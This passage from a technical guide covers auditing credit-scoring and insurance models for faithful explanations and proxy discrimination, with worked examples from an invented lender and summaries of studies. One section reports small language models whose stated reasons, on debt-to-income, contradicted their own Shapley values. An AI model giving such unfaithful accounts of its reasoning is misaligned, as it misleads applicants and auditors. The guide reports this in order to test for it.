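Cross-checking one method against another has a similar weakness. Two methods can share a flaw, so their agreement proves less than it seems to.

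An auditor can test the software on a model whose workings they know. Given the invented lender's formula and applicants, a SHAP program with marginal filling should reproduce the contributions already worked out by hand and give zero to any input the formula ignores. If it doesn't, the program is faulty or its settings differ from the documented ones. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a method can work on a three-input scorecard and fail on a model with hundreds of related inputs, so the known model should be about as complicated as the real one.

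### How tools on the market performed

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports checks of this kind on tools that lenders can buy or download. The researchers worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and seven technology companies contributed tools. The data came from a US credit bureau and covered people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built two simpler models with 44 inputs each (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two complex ones with 652 inputs each (a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network). Some of the companies also supplied their own models.

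For the test on refusals, the researchers drew 3,000 applicants to whom the boosted-tree model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, each named four inputs behind every refusal. The researchers then checked whether the model would approve another applicant with nearly the same values on those four inputs, and whether it would approve the refused applicant after they changed the inputs in a favourable direction. They used four randomly chosen inputs as the benchmark.

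The average results for the complex models were:

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values towards default (4 tools) | 4% | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

On these models, LIME was barely better than picking inputs at random, and changing the inputs it picked sometimes raised the predicted risk. The other two tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their Shapley values, ignoring whether an input had helped or hurt the applicant. They did worse than the four in the table, and for one of them 24% of similar applicants would have got approval. They did worse because ranking by absolute size can present an input that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. For example, a tool that lists three inputs this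 way for the invented lender's applicant who scored 0.40 would include a clean payment record.

The weaker tools did well on the simpler models, so a vendor's demonstration on a small scorecard is poor evidence that its tool will faithfully explain a model with 652 inputs.

Even the best tool found changes that led to approval for only 15% of refused applicants. Some applicants were far from the cut-off, and changing four of 652 inputs has a limited effect. The inputs are also related, so someone who resembles the applicant on four of them tends to resemble the applicant on many others, whereas the second check changed only the four. Blattner and Spiess conclude that a named input often represents a group of related inputs, and that treating it as the sole cause is likely to be incomplete.

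The faithful tools mostly agreed with each other, especially once the researchers grouped related inputs. But the weak tools also tended to give similar explanations, so an auditor who compared two of them could have been wrongly reassured by their agreement.

The verdict depended on the task, and no tool was best at all of them:

| Task | What the better tools did | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
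| Reasons for refusal | Named inputs that set refused applicants apart from approved ones | Changing a few of those inputs rarely reversed the refusal |
| Fair lending | Found inputs linked to a large part of the gap between groups | Dropping those few inputs hurt accuracy and did little for fairness |
| Model risk management | Found inputs behind much of the model's overall behaviour, and behind its changes on data from a later period | A short list can miss how the model treats unusual cases |

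Nobody knew the true reasons for the models' predictions, so the researchers could rank the tools against each other and against chance, but could not establish that any named input was the real cause. The credit bureau also required them to hide many input names. The results don't identify the companies, so a lender cannot use them to choose a vendor, but it can copy the two checks, which need only the model and a file of past applicants.

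### When the tests disagree

An auditor who runs several faithfulness tests may find that they favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published criteria and sorted them into three families:

- The contributions should predict how far the output moves when inputs change.
- Disturbing the named inputs should move the output.
- Keeping the named inputs should be enough to preserve the output.

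They took three of the criteria and proved that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, including credit data. One test removes the highest-ranked inputs first and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another adds inputs back, highest-ranked first, and measures how quickly certainty returns. The version that did best when inputs were added back came only sixth when they were removed. Results varied a lot across datasets and models, so the exact order matters less than the finding that no version did best everywhere.

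Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these criteria is the single correct one, because the same explanation can mean different things. "Clinic payments" could mean that the applicant would have got the loan without them, or that the lender refuses anyone who has them. At the invented lender, the first reading is true of the applicant who scored 0.40 and the second is false. The auditor should therefore write down what the explanation is supposed to establish and choose a test that fits. The payee test fits the US rule on medical information. If the claim is that certain facts guaranteed a refusal, the auditor should search for an applicant with the same facts who got the loan.

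### Simple models, or simple explanations of complex models

If explanations of complex models are this fragile, a regulator might prefer to require models that anyone can read. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when that is a good idea. In their theory, a lender builds a prediction model $f$ and a regulator oversees it. The two want somewhat different things. For example, the lender cares about profit while the regulator also wants small gaps between groups. The regulator can't take in the whole model, only a simple summary of it, which is the linear formula in a few chosen inputs $x_S$ that best fits the model's outputs:

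$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \beta^{\top} x_S)^2\big]$$

The regulator has two options. It can allow only models simple enough to read in full, which prevents the lender from hiding what its model does but makes predictions less accurate. Or it can allow complex models and restrict what the summary may look like, which keeps most of the accuracy but leaves some of the lender's behaviour hidden.

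Requiring simple models can be the better option only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in a few terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. If a five-input scorecard predicts default almost as well as any other model, and the lender could spread an objectionable pattern over hundreds of inputs, the regulator should require the scorecard. If good prediction needs hundreds of inputs but the conflict involves only a few of them, the regulator should allow the complex model and monitor those few.

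The choice of inputs for the summary also matters. Most explanation tools pick the inputs that best describe the model's average behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator generally does better with a summary aimed at the conflict. If the invented lender's regulator could see only one input, the best general summary would use income, but a summary aimed at disability would use clinic payments, which account for 0.10 of the 0.12 gap in average scores.

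They tested the theory on US credit-bureau data, using a boosted-tree model with more than 500 inputs. Without restrictions, the lender's approval rate would be 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. Requiring a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Allowing the complex model but restricting a general summary of it cut the gap to 0.9 points, and restricting a summary aimed at group differences brought the gap close to zero.

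These results are a good reason not to assume that a readable model is fair. They aren't conclusive for every lender, because they come from one dataset and the theory assumes that the regulator's summary is accurate. If the lender supplies the summary, someone has to check its accuracy first.

### From contributions to reason codes

A refused applicant in the United States doesn't receive Shapley values. The adverse action notice contains phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which lenders call reason codes. A typical procedure has four steps:

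1. Compute each input's contribution relative to a comparison group.
2. Add up the contributions of related inputs.
3. Rank the groups that counted against the applicant and keep up to four.
4. Replace each group with its reason code.

Grouping related inputs can change the reasons a notice gives. Suppose recent applications for credit contributed 0.05 towards a refusal, high card use contributed 0.06, and payments 30, 60 and 90 days late contributed 0.04 each. Without grouping, a notice with two reasons would mention card use and recent applications. With grouping, late payments come first, with a combined 0.12. FinRegLab considers grouping particularly important for machine-learning models, because each of their many inputs has only a small effect. But Blattner and Spiess could not test how inputs are turned into reasons, because the input names they needed to assign reason codes were hidden.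 Their favourable results therefore apply only to the inputs on which a notice is based.

Even when an explanation is calculated faithfully, a vague reason code can hide the result from the applicant. If the hypothetical lender translated clinic payments into "bank account activity", the applicant could not tell that medical spending had counted against them. The auditor should check whether an applicant could recognise the fact behind each code in the lender's table.

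A notice can also list inputs that didn't decide the case. This happens most simply when a rule outside the model makes the decision. For example, a lender may refuse everyone with a bankruptcy on file, whatever their score. If its software explains only the score, the notice to one of these applicants may list high credit card use as the reason for the refusal.

Interactions cause a less obvious version of the problem. Shanklin and colleagues give an example based on the Wells Fargo method of Nair and colleagues, in which the effects are increases in the log-odds of default. A short credit history and high card use together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally:

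| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the applicant missed the cut-off by 3.5. Correcting either listed factor would leave the refusal in place, while correcting either unlisted one would reverse it. If the card use was misreported, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

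Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking the law should prefer, but they argue that the comparison file should represent an applicant close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the actual applicant fell short. Nair and colleagues used a more favourable profile in their published example.

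For a random sample of refusals, an auditor can rerun the model with more favorable values for the factors behind each stated reason, first one at a time and then together, and do the same for the factors that the notice left out. If improving an omitted factor would have reversed the decision and improving the stated ones would not, the lender should have to justify its ranking. The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that lenders must validate explanation methods, but it withdrew the circular in 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons did not depend on the circular and still applies.

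### Reasons that language models give for their own predictions

Large language models can estimate credit risk from a written list of an applicant's details and generate fluent explanations of their estimates, which a lender might copy into a notice. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) checked whether such explanations match the models' behaviour. They gave LendingClub loan records with 21 inputs to three small open models released in 2024 and asked for the probability of repayment. They also asked each model whether each input raised that probability, lowered it or made no difference. Then they computed Shapley values for 250 loans and compared them with the models' answers about the inputs.

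The direction of effect that each model gave often matched its Shapley values, and all three models matched on the lender's own risk grade. The clearest mismatch was on the debt-to-income ratio. Google's Gemma-2-9B answered that a higher ratio made repayment less likely, but its Shapley values showed that high ratios raised its predicted probability of repayment. A refusal notice based on that answer would have listed the applicant's debts as a reason for refusal, even though they had improved the applicant's score.

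Part of this mismatch could be sampling error. Each explanation took about 440 runs of the language model, so AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orders of the inputs. The models were also far weaker than those available in late 2026, so it is unclear how large the problem is today. An auditor can test any model's stated reason by changing the debt-to-income ratio in a set of files, leaving everything else alone, and running the model again. If the predictions don't move in the stated direction, the stated reason is wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

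### What people make of a faithful explanation

A faithful explanation can still mislead its readers. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed 350 people a model's predictions and asked them to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had trained the model on data altered to disadvantage women. The model used gender directly for some participants, while for others it used the applicant's university and counted women's colleges against the applicant. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

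The charts helped people notice the bias when they showed gender, but made no significant difference when the bias came from the applicant's university, even though the chart showed which input was responsible. One participant accepted the model's low rating of a women's college and wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". In both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who didn't.

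The researchers then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which colleges mostly women attend. With this information and the charts, people in the university version recognised the bias more often and approved more women than before. Their decisions were still not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither charts nor warnings. The participants were paid online volunteers, and trained loan officers might do better. But a loan officer who sees "clinic payments: −0.205" has the same difficulty, because the line doesn't show the link to disability. An auditor's report should state next to this input that 50% of applicants with a disability have clinic payments, compared with 10% of other applicants.

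Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half. Scores on faithfulness tests didn't predict which explanations people found clear. The version that did best when the top-ranked inputs were removed was among those that reviewers found most confusing. Managers therefore can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how much sense it makes to them, or assume that they will understand one that tests well.

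### What to require from the lender or its supplier

A supplier can produce explanations that make a non-compliant model look compliant. Even an honest supplier must choose among many defensible settings, and may choose those that give reassuring results. The auditor should therefore compute the explanations independently and treat the supplier's explanations as claims to check. Besides the model, the applicants' files and the decision log, the auditor needs the explanation code with its settings and reference population, any rules applied outside the model, the table of reason codes, and the notices that applicants received.

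The auditor should write down the method and tests before seeing any results, choose the sample, and run everything on a computer that the supplier doesn't control. After confirming that the model is the right one by reproducing the logged scores, the auditor can recompute the reasons for a random sample of refusals and compare them with the notices. If 1% of notices were wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong notice. Finding none in 300 is therefore good evidence that errors are rare, but it doesn't show that there are none.

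If the supplier allows only queries, the auditor should send the test files through the same channel as ordinary applications. If the supplier refuses even queries, the auditor cannot confirm what the model would have done with different data. The report should then attribute the explanations to the supplier and state that nobody independent has tested them.

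## Finding bias against protected groups in credit decisions

Once an auditor has explanations that match the model, the search for bias takes five steps:

1. Measure the gap between groups in scores and in decisions.
2. Test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
3. Split the gap among the model's inputs.
4. Test whether the inputs with the largest shares are proxies for the protected attribute.
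5. Ask whether the lender has a business justification for using each of them.

An auditor who goes straight to the explanations may focus on the wrong input. Income has the largest average effect on the invented lender's scores, but it accounts for little of the score gap between applicants with and without a disability.

### Could the gap be chance?

For approval rates, the usual check is a chi-squared test, which compares the actual numbers of approvals and refusals with the numbers expected if both groups had the same approval rate. Suppose the auditor draws 50 applicants from each of the invented lender's groups and finds 42 approvals in group A and 30 in group B. With equal rates, each group would have 36 approvals and 14 refusals. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

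$$\chi^2 = 2 \times \frac{6^2}{36} + 2 \times \frac{6^2}{14} = 2.0 + 5.1 = 7.1$$

If the lender approved both groups at the same rate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) extends the test to other definitions of fairness. To compare true-positive rates, the auditor runs the test only on people who repaid. To check calibration, they compare the groups' repayment rates within bands of similar scores and add up the test statistics across the bands. These tests account for sample size, unlike the 0.8 threshold for approval-rate ratios.

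Significance tests don't measure how much a gap matters. With 100,000 applicants per group, the difference between approval rates of 80% and 79% would be statistically significant. With a small sample, a test can miss a serious gap, so a pass is weak evidence of equal treatment unless the sample was large enough to detect a gap worth worrying about. An auditor who runs 20 tests at the 5% significance level on a model with no gaps should expect about one false alarm, which is another reason to choose the main test in advance.

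Lenders often reply that the groups differ in creditworthiness, so auditors should compare similar applicants. The CFPB has done this with a measure that Kumar and colleagues describe, the "conditional marginal effect", which is the extra chance of refusal for members of a group when other legitimate credit characteristics are held constant. They point out that calling a characteristic legitimate involves a judgement about what it really measures.

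That judgement can determine the result. Among the invented lender's applicants with a good income and a late payment, 90% of group A and 50% of group B get a loan, because the model decides these cases based on clinic payments. If the auditor also holds clinic payments constant, the gap disappears, because the model gives the same answer to any two people with the same three inputs. A comparison that controls for every input therefore cannot reveal a proxy, although it can reveal whether loan officers overrule the model more often for one group.

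### Splitting the gap among the inputs

The invented lender's average score is 0.70 in group A and 0.58 in group B. Because the formula adds up its inputs, each input's share of this gap is its weight times the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$\underbrace{0.20\,(0.6-0.5)}_{\text{income: } 0.02} + \underbrace{0.15\,(0.7-0.7)}_{\text{payment record: } 0} - \underbrace{0.25\,(0.1-0.5)}_{\text{clinic payments: } -0.10} = 0.12$$

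Clinic payments account for 0.10 of the 0.12, or 83%, and income for the other 0.02.

For models that don't simply add up their inputs, the auditor can use Shapley values. In the method described in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, the auditor averages each input's Shapley values within each group, then subtracts one group's average from the other's. The differences add up to the gap between the groups' average scores because each applicant's Shapley values add up to their score minus a constant that is the same for every applicant. At the invented lender, clinic payments contribute an average of +0.02 in group A and −0.08 in group B, which gives the same 0.10 difference.

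The auditor can split the gap in approval rates in the same way, using Shapley values for the decision instead of the score:

| Input | Share of the score gap | Share of the approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic payments | 0.10 (83%) | 19.2 points (82%) |
| Income | 0.02 (17%) | 4.2 points (18%) |
| Payment record | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.12 | 23.4 points |

Income ranks first in overall importance because it varies a lot from one applicant to another. It varies much less between the groups, since 60% of group A and 50% of group B have a good income. An input that barely matters overall can account for a large part of a gap if one group has it far more often, so the auditor should split the gap among all the inputs. As with importance rankings, the auditor should group closely related inputs first, so that a large combined share isn't missed because it is spread across many inputs.

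### Giving everyone the same value

Hurlin and colleagues propose another way to find the inputs behind a gap, which they call a fairness partial dependence plot. The auditor gives every applicant the same value for one input, reruns the model and repeats the fairness test. If some value makes a significant gap insignificant, the input is a "candidate variable". For the invented lender, with 400 applicants per group who match the true rates, the results are:

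| Change to every file | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 23.4 | 54.0 |
| Good income | 97% | 85% | 12 | 35.2 |
| Low income | 63% | 35% | 28 | 62.7 |
| Clean payment record | 96% | 75% | 21 | 71.1 |
| Late payment | 54% | 25% | 29 | 70.4 |
| No clinic payments | 88% | 85% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Clinic payments | 42% | 35% | 7 | 4.1 |

Only removing clinic payments brings the statistic below 3.84, so clinic payments are the only candidate. However, whether a feature counts as a candidate depends on sample size. With 40 applicants per group, the model would also pass if everyone were given a good income, because the sample is too small to detect the 12-point gap that remains. With 2,000 per group, the model would fail even after clinic payments were removed, because the test would detect the remaining 3-point gap. The auditor should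 report how far each change narrows the gap as well as whether the model passes.

Hurlin and colleagues tried the method on a public set of 1,000 German loans, 310 of them labelled as loans to women. They trained six kinds of model without gender. Most passed, but a neural network failed the test of equal approval rates. A variant of the decision tree also failed, although the original tree passed and the two differed only in the range of settings the software searched. A lender following normal practice could have produced either tree.

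In the tree that failed, six of the 14 inputs were candidates. Five were ordinary credit factors such as savings and account status. The sixth, whether the borrower had a telephone, was only weakly related to gender or default, so an auditor who looked only for inputs strongly correlated with gender would have missed it. Giving every borrower the same value for the telephone input raised the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal) from 0.02 to 0.52 and lowered the AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833.

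These findings are not good evidence about women and credit. Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 loans, and a sample of that size would usually miss a gender gap of less than about 6 points. The widely used original data also contain severe coding errors, according to the documentation for a corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), which dates the loans to 1973–1975. Women who are or have been married share a code with single men, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. The 310 borrowers counted as women probably include single men.

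Hurlin and colleagues also used 2005 data on 25,983 Taiwanese credit-card customers, this time testing the models on customers left out of training. Only two models, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, failed the test of equal approval rates for men and women. This analysis is a better test of the method, but the data are two decades old and come from one country.

### Why a share of the gap does not prove discrimination

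An input can account for most of a gap between groups because the groups really differ in risk, because the lender measured the input badly for one group, or because the lender's records of past defaults are wrong. These causes can produce the same split of the gap among inputs, as the SHAP tutorial shows with simulated credit files for men and women who are equally likely to default.

When the simulation understated women's incomes, the model rated women as riskier, and splitting the gap in ratings among the model's inputs correctly traced it to reported income. The result would have been the same if women really had earned less. The lender should correct the data if incomes are understated, but has to decide how to treat the difference if it is real.

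Errors in the default records are harder to trace. The tutorial simulated a lender that failed to record some defaults by women. At first no gap appeared, because none of the inputs was associated with sex. The tutorial then added a score for purchases of "brand X", which was associated with sex. The model now rated women as less risky, and the split assigned the gap to brand X even though the lender had measured those purchases correctly.

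The tutorial suggests training a test copy of the model with sex as an input. In the simulation, brand X's share of the gap moved entirely to sex, while the share caused by badly measured job histories did not change. This separated the two problems, but the separation may be less clear in real data. The copy is only for diagnosis, since a lender could not lawfully use it to decide who gets a loan.

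*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examined 89,465 home-purchase loan applications in New York State in 2022 and found a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in refusal rates. It attributes 6.1 points to financial differences: 2.4 to debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the home's value. It treats the other 1.9 points as a lower bound on direct discrimination.

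The 6.1 points may not be justified, because a lender can give a financial factor more weight than the risk supports. The study also estimates that an unmeasured factor could account for the 1.9 points without discrimination if it raised the risk of refusal by 68% and were equally strongly associated with race. Savings or gaps in employment could plausibly have effects nearly that strong, so calling the 1.9 points a "lower bound" on discrimination is too strong.

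Differences between applicant pools can also affect the size of a racial gap. In *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research compared ten mortgage lenders. At every one, a larger share of Black than of white applicants had debt payments of at least half their income, but the size of the difference varied. The same scoring formula could therefore produce a large racial gap at one lender and a small one at another. Cornerstone Research also notes that credit scores are in the confidential version of the US mortgage data, so an outsider with only the public records can't control for them.

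### Gaps that averages hide

A lender can approve two groups at the same overall rate and still treat one of them worse in part of its business. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applications for small loans in both groups, but for large loans it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Half of group A's applications and 70% of group B's are for small loans. The overall approval rate is then 75% in both groups, although for large loans the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is only 0.67.

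Opposite effects can also cancel out within a model. When the SHAP tutorial combined the missing defaults with understated job histories for women, men and women had about the same average score, but the split showed two large contributions in opposite directions. Women who did not shop at brand X lost points because of the job-history error, without any offsetting gain.

Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, looked for hidden gaps in 157,269 New York mortgage applications from 2017. They trained models to predict which applications lenders declined, with race as an input, and calculated race's share of the total importance of all inputs. They then split the applications at the median loan amount and trained new models on each half:

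| Model | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 3% | 1% | 91% |

An auditor who saw only the random forest for all loans would have concluded that race hardly mattered.

The 91% is weak evidence of a large racial gap. It is a share of the total importance, so it could be a large part of a small total, and the overall correlation between race and refusal was only 0.04. Each column also describes a separately trained model, so the table does not show one model behaving differently for large loans. Giudici and Neelakantan tested whether the importance rankings differed between smaller and larger loans. They got nearly the same result for both kinds of model, but called the difference significant for logistic regression and not significant for the random forest. With only six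 inputs to rank, the test could provide little evidence either way.

An auditor can avoid these problems by running the lender's actual model on each type of loan and reporting the gap in percentage points. The auditor should decide beforehand how to divide the loans, for example by product, loan size and sales channel, because searching through enough subgroups will turn up a gap by chance.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, used 446,902 New York applications from 2017 and left race out of the models. They examined whether the models' largest prediction errors were concentrated in one racial group. To check whether the difference between groups could be due to chance, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. For all four kinds of model they tried, the real difference was larger than in any of the shuffles.

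Atif and Giudici also retrained each model without one input at a time. Removing the purpose of the loan improved their fairness score the most, but the racial difference stayed significant and the models became less accurate. This doesn't establish that loan purpose caused the difference. In their simulation, where one group was nine times as large as the other, the score also improved when they deliberately made the predictions for the smaller group worse. The mortgage data are about as unbalanced, and the test statistic, which corrects for group sizes, grew in all four models after they removed loan purpose. The evidence that errors differed by race is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which input caused the difference.

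The models in both mortgage studies predict lenders' past decisions rather than whether borrowers repaid, so they can reveal patterns in those decisions but can't show whether the refused applicants were good risks.

### Testing the leading inputs as proxies

After splitting the gap among the inputs, the auditor tests whether those with the largest shares carry information about group membership. The Bayes factor is enough to test a single input, and for clinic payments it is 5. To test many inputs together, the auditor can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the lender's inputs. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the inputs carry no information about group membership.

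Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, checked for gender bias in models trained on the Taiwanese credit-card data. They built 12 default models, one for each combination of two model types, three ways of balancing the data, and inputs with or without personal details such as age and marital status. All 12 did well on three common fairness measures, with approval-rate ratios close to 1. Yet models trained to predict gender from the other inputs reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Among the personal details, age and marital status predicted gender best, and among the financial inputs, the credit limit and the latest bill did.

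Navya and colleagues conclude that the default models discriminate in a way that fairness measures miss. Their results don't establish this, because the data can contain information about gender that doesn't affect the decisions. The invented lender's three inputs predict disability with an AUC of 0.73, and its score alone predicts it with an AUC of 0.71, so the score retains nearly all of the information. If the lender kept clinic payments on file but stopped scoring them, the first AUC would stay at 0.73 and the second would fall to 0.55. The auditor should therefore calculate both. The approval-rate ratios in the Taiwanese study suggest that the information about gender had little effect on the decisions.

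Navya and colleagues also compared the inputs' Shapley values for men and women and found the clearest difference for age. They took this as a sign that the models assess men and women differently. But the average Shapley values can differ just because the men and women in the data have different ages. The invented lender applies the same formula to everyone, and the average contribution of clinic payments still differs between the groups.

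### Same decision, different reasons

Some researchers argue that a model can be unfair even when its decisions are equal across groups, if it reaches them for different reasons. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) tested for this by pairing each applicant with a person from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and similar finances. They then calculated how much each input contributed to the two predictions and scored the difference between the two patterns from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite).

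They applied the test to neural networks trained on four datasets: simulated data, the German loans, US census records of income, and US mortgage applications from 2024. On the German data, a network with no fairness adjustment gave 68% of people the same prediction as their partner but for different reasons. Three standard methods for making predictions fairer raised this share to about 90% because they made more of the paired predictions agree. The explanations themselves differed about as much with these methods (an average score of 0.54 to 0.55) as without them (0.56). On the mortgage data, the share was about half with or without such methods.

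Explanations can differ between groups even when the rule is the same, so Popoola and Sheppard go too far in describing this pattern as disparate treatment. For example, the invented lender approves two people who both have a good income and a clean record, but only one has clinic payments. Compared with the average applicant, income and payment record contribute the same amount for both people, while clinic payments add 0.045 for one and subtract 0.205 for the other. On Popoola and Sheppard's scale, the two explanations differ by 0.71, more than the average for any model they tested, although the lender used the same formula for both people. A high score is a good reason to look for a proxy, but it can't show that the lender has separate standards for each group.

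The data are another weakness. The German gender labels are unreliable, as explained above. The mortgage data are recent, but they may include an input that reveals the lender's decision, for example because lenders recorded it differently for refused applications. The network with no fairness adjustment predicted lenders' decisions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, while none of Atif and Giudici's models exceeded 0.74 on the older New York data.

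### Finding a proxy in a single decision

Group statistics can't show whether a proxy decided a particular person's case. To check this, Sonna and Grastien use abductive explanations, the minimal sets of facts that guarantee a decision. They add "background knowledge", a list of rules that all real applicants satisfy. An explanation involves proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but, given those rules, fits only people with the same value of that attribute. A decision is biased if every explanation for it either includes the protected attribute or involves proxy discrimination.

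Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model trained on the German data rates as a good risk. One explanation for the rating consists of his age, his savings, the length of his loan, its purpose (buying a car), and his being single. The explanation doesn't mention gender, but no single woman in the data borrowed for a car, so it fits only men. They therefore classify the decision as biased.

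Sonna and Grastien consider some of these proxies justified, because the same underlying ability to repay, which they call *aptitude*, may show up in different facts depending on a person's group. The auditor therefore specifies which facts in one group correspond to which facts in the other, and checks whether the corresponding explanation leads to the same decision. For Yahya, the corresponding explanation describes a woman of similar age, savings and loan length who is not single. The model rates her as a good risk too, so they call the decision about him fair despite the proxy.

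Both steps depend heavily on the auditor's assumptions. The rule about single women and car loans comes from 1,000 old records in which the field for sex and marital status is unreliable, so the rule may reflect a coding error. Even if the data were accurate, the absence of such women from a small sample would not prove that none exist.

The method also detects only proxies that reveal the protected attribute with certainty. At the invented lender, clinic payments multiply the odds of disability by five, but they would not count as a proxy because 10% of people without a disability also make them. Clinic payments would count if the auditor added a rule that only people with a disability make them, even though the lender's decisions would be the same.

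The choice of corresponding facts matters just as much. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a disability because of a low income and clinic payments. If the auditor assumes that the payments are an ordinary cost of disability and don't predict repayment, the corresponding person in group A has a low income but no clinic payments. With a clean record, that person gets a loan, so the refusal is unfair. If the auditor assumes that medical costs leave anyone with less money for repayments, the corresponding person also has clinic payments. The lender refuses that person too, so the decision is fair.

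The method is useful because it requires the auditor to write down these assumptions, so the lender or a court can challenge them. Sonna and Grastien illustrate it with a few applicants and a small model that uses only yes-or-no inputs, so we don't yet know how well it would work on a lender's full model.

### Does the lender have a business justification?

When an input accounts for much of a gap, the last step is to ask whether the lender has a good enough reason to use it. The US rule on medical information probably settles this for clinic payments. This question matters most under the Fair Housing Act and the state laws that recognise disparate impact, because a proxy claim under ECOA now depends on the lender's intent.

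Lenders usually answer that the input predicts default. That is not enough, because a proxy can predict default merely by sorting people into groups. Suppose that 10% of group A and 14% of group B would default, and that within each group clinic payments make no difference. People with clinic payments are more likely to belong to group B, so the lender would see a difference in its combined data:

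$$\text{With clinic payments: } 0.444 \times 10\% + 0.556 \times 14\% = 12.2\%$$

$$\text{Without: } 0.878 \times 10\% + 0.122 \times 14\% = 10.5\%$$

Clinic payments appear to raise the default rate by 1.7 points, but only because they indicate disability. The auditor should therefore check whether the input predicts default within each group. Hurlin and colleagues describe two published methods based on similar reasoning. One estimates the effects of the permitted inputs in a model that includes the protected attribute, then uses only those effects to make predictions. The other, the input accountability test, rejects an input if the variation in it that default doesn't explain is correlated with the protected attribute.

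A lender also has to justify the size of the effect. The invented lender deducts 0.25 for clinic payments but only 0.15 for a late payment. To defend that, it would need evidence that clinic payments are a stronger sign of default than a late payment. If they predict default only slightly, a much smaller deduction would serve the lender's purpose and narrow the gap.

Many lenders will not have enough data to tell whether borrowers with clinic payments default more often than similar borrowers. Refused applicants have no repayment record. Every borrower with clinic payments has a good income and a clean record, so the auditor can compare them only with other borrowers who have both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 10% and 12%, the invented lender would need about 2,400 borrowers with clinic payments. They make up 9% of its borrowers, so it would need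 records of about 28,000 loans, and more to check each group separately. A smaller lender could not show such a difference from its own records and would need other evidence to defend the deduction.

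## Testing insurance prices for proxy discrimination

The tests for credit decisions need adapting for insurance, because an insurer's pricing model produces a premium rather than an approval or refusal. An auditor can easily compare average premiums between groups, but a gap may be lawful because insurers are generally allowed to charge more for higher risks. The auditor has to work out how much of a price difference reflects the risk associated with a permitted rating factor (an input to the premium), and how much reflects what that factor reveals about the customer's sex or ethnicity.

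The same factor often predicts risk and also acts as a proxy for a protected attribute. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of diabetes, which predicts health costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups. Dropping diabetes from the model would discard information about risk. The paper's method keeps such factors and removes only the part of the price that comes from using them to infer the protected attribute.

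### The discrimination-free price

Suppose a car insurer is not allowed to base prices on sex, as in the EU, and sets them by car type alone. There are two car types, which are equally common, and half of all drivers are men.

| Car type | Expected yearly claims, men | Expected yearly claims, women | Share of drivers who are men | Price if the insurer ignores sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
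| 1 | €600 | €400 | 90% | €580 | €500 |
| 0 | €500 | €300 | 10% | €320 | €400 |

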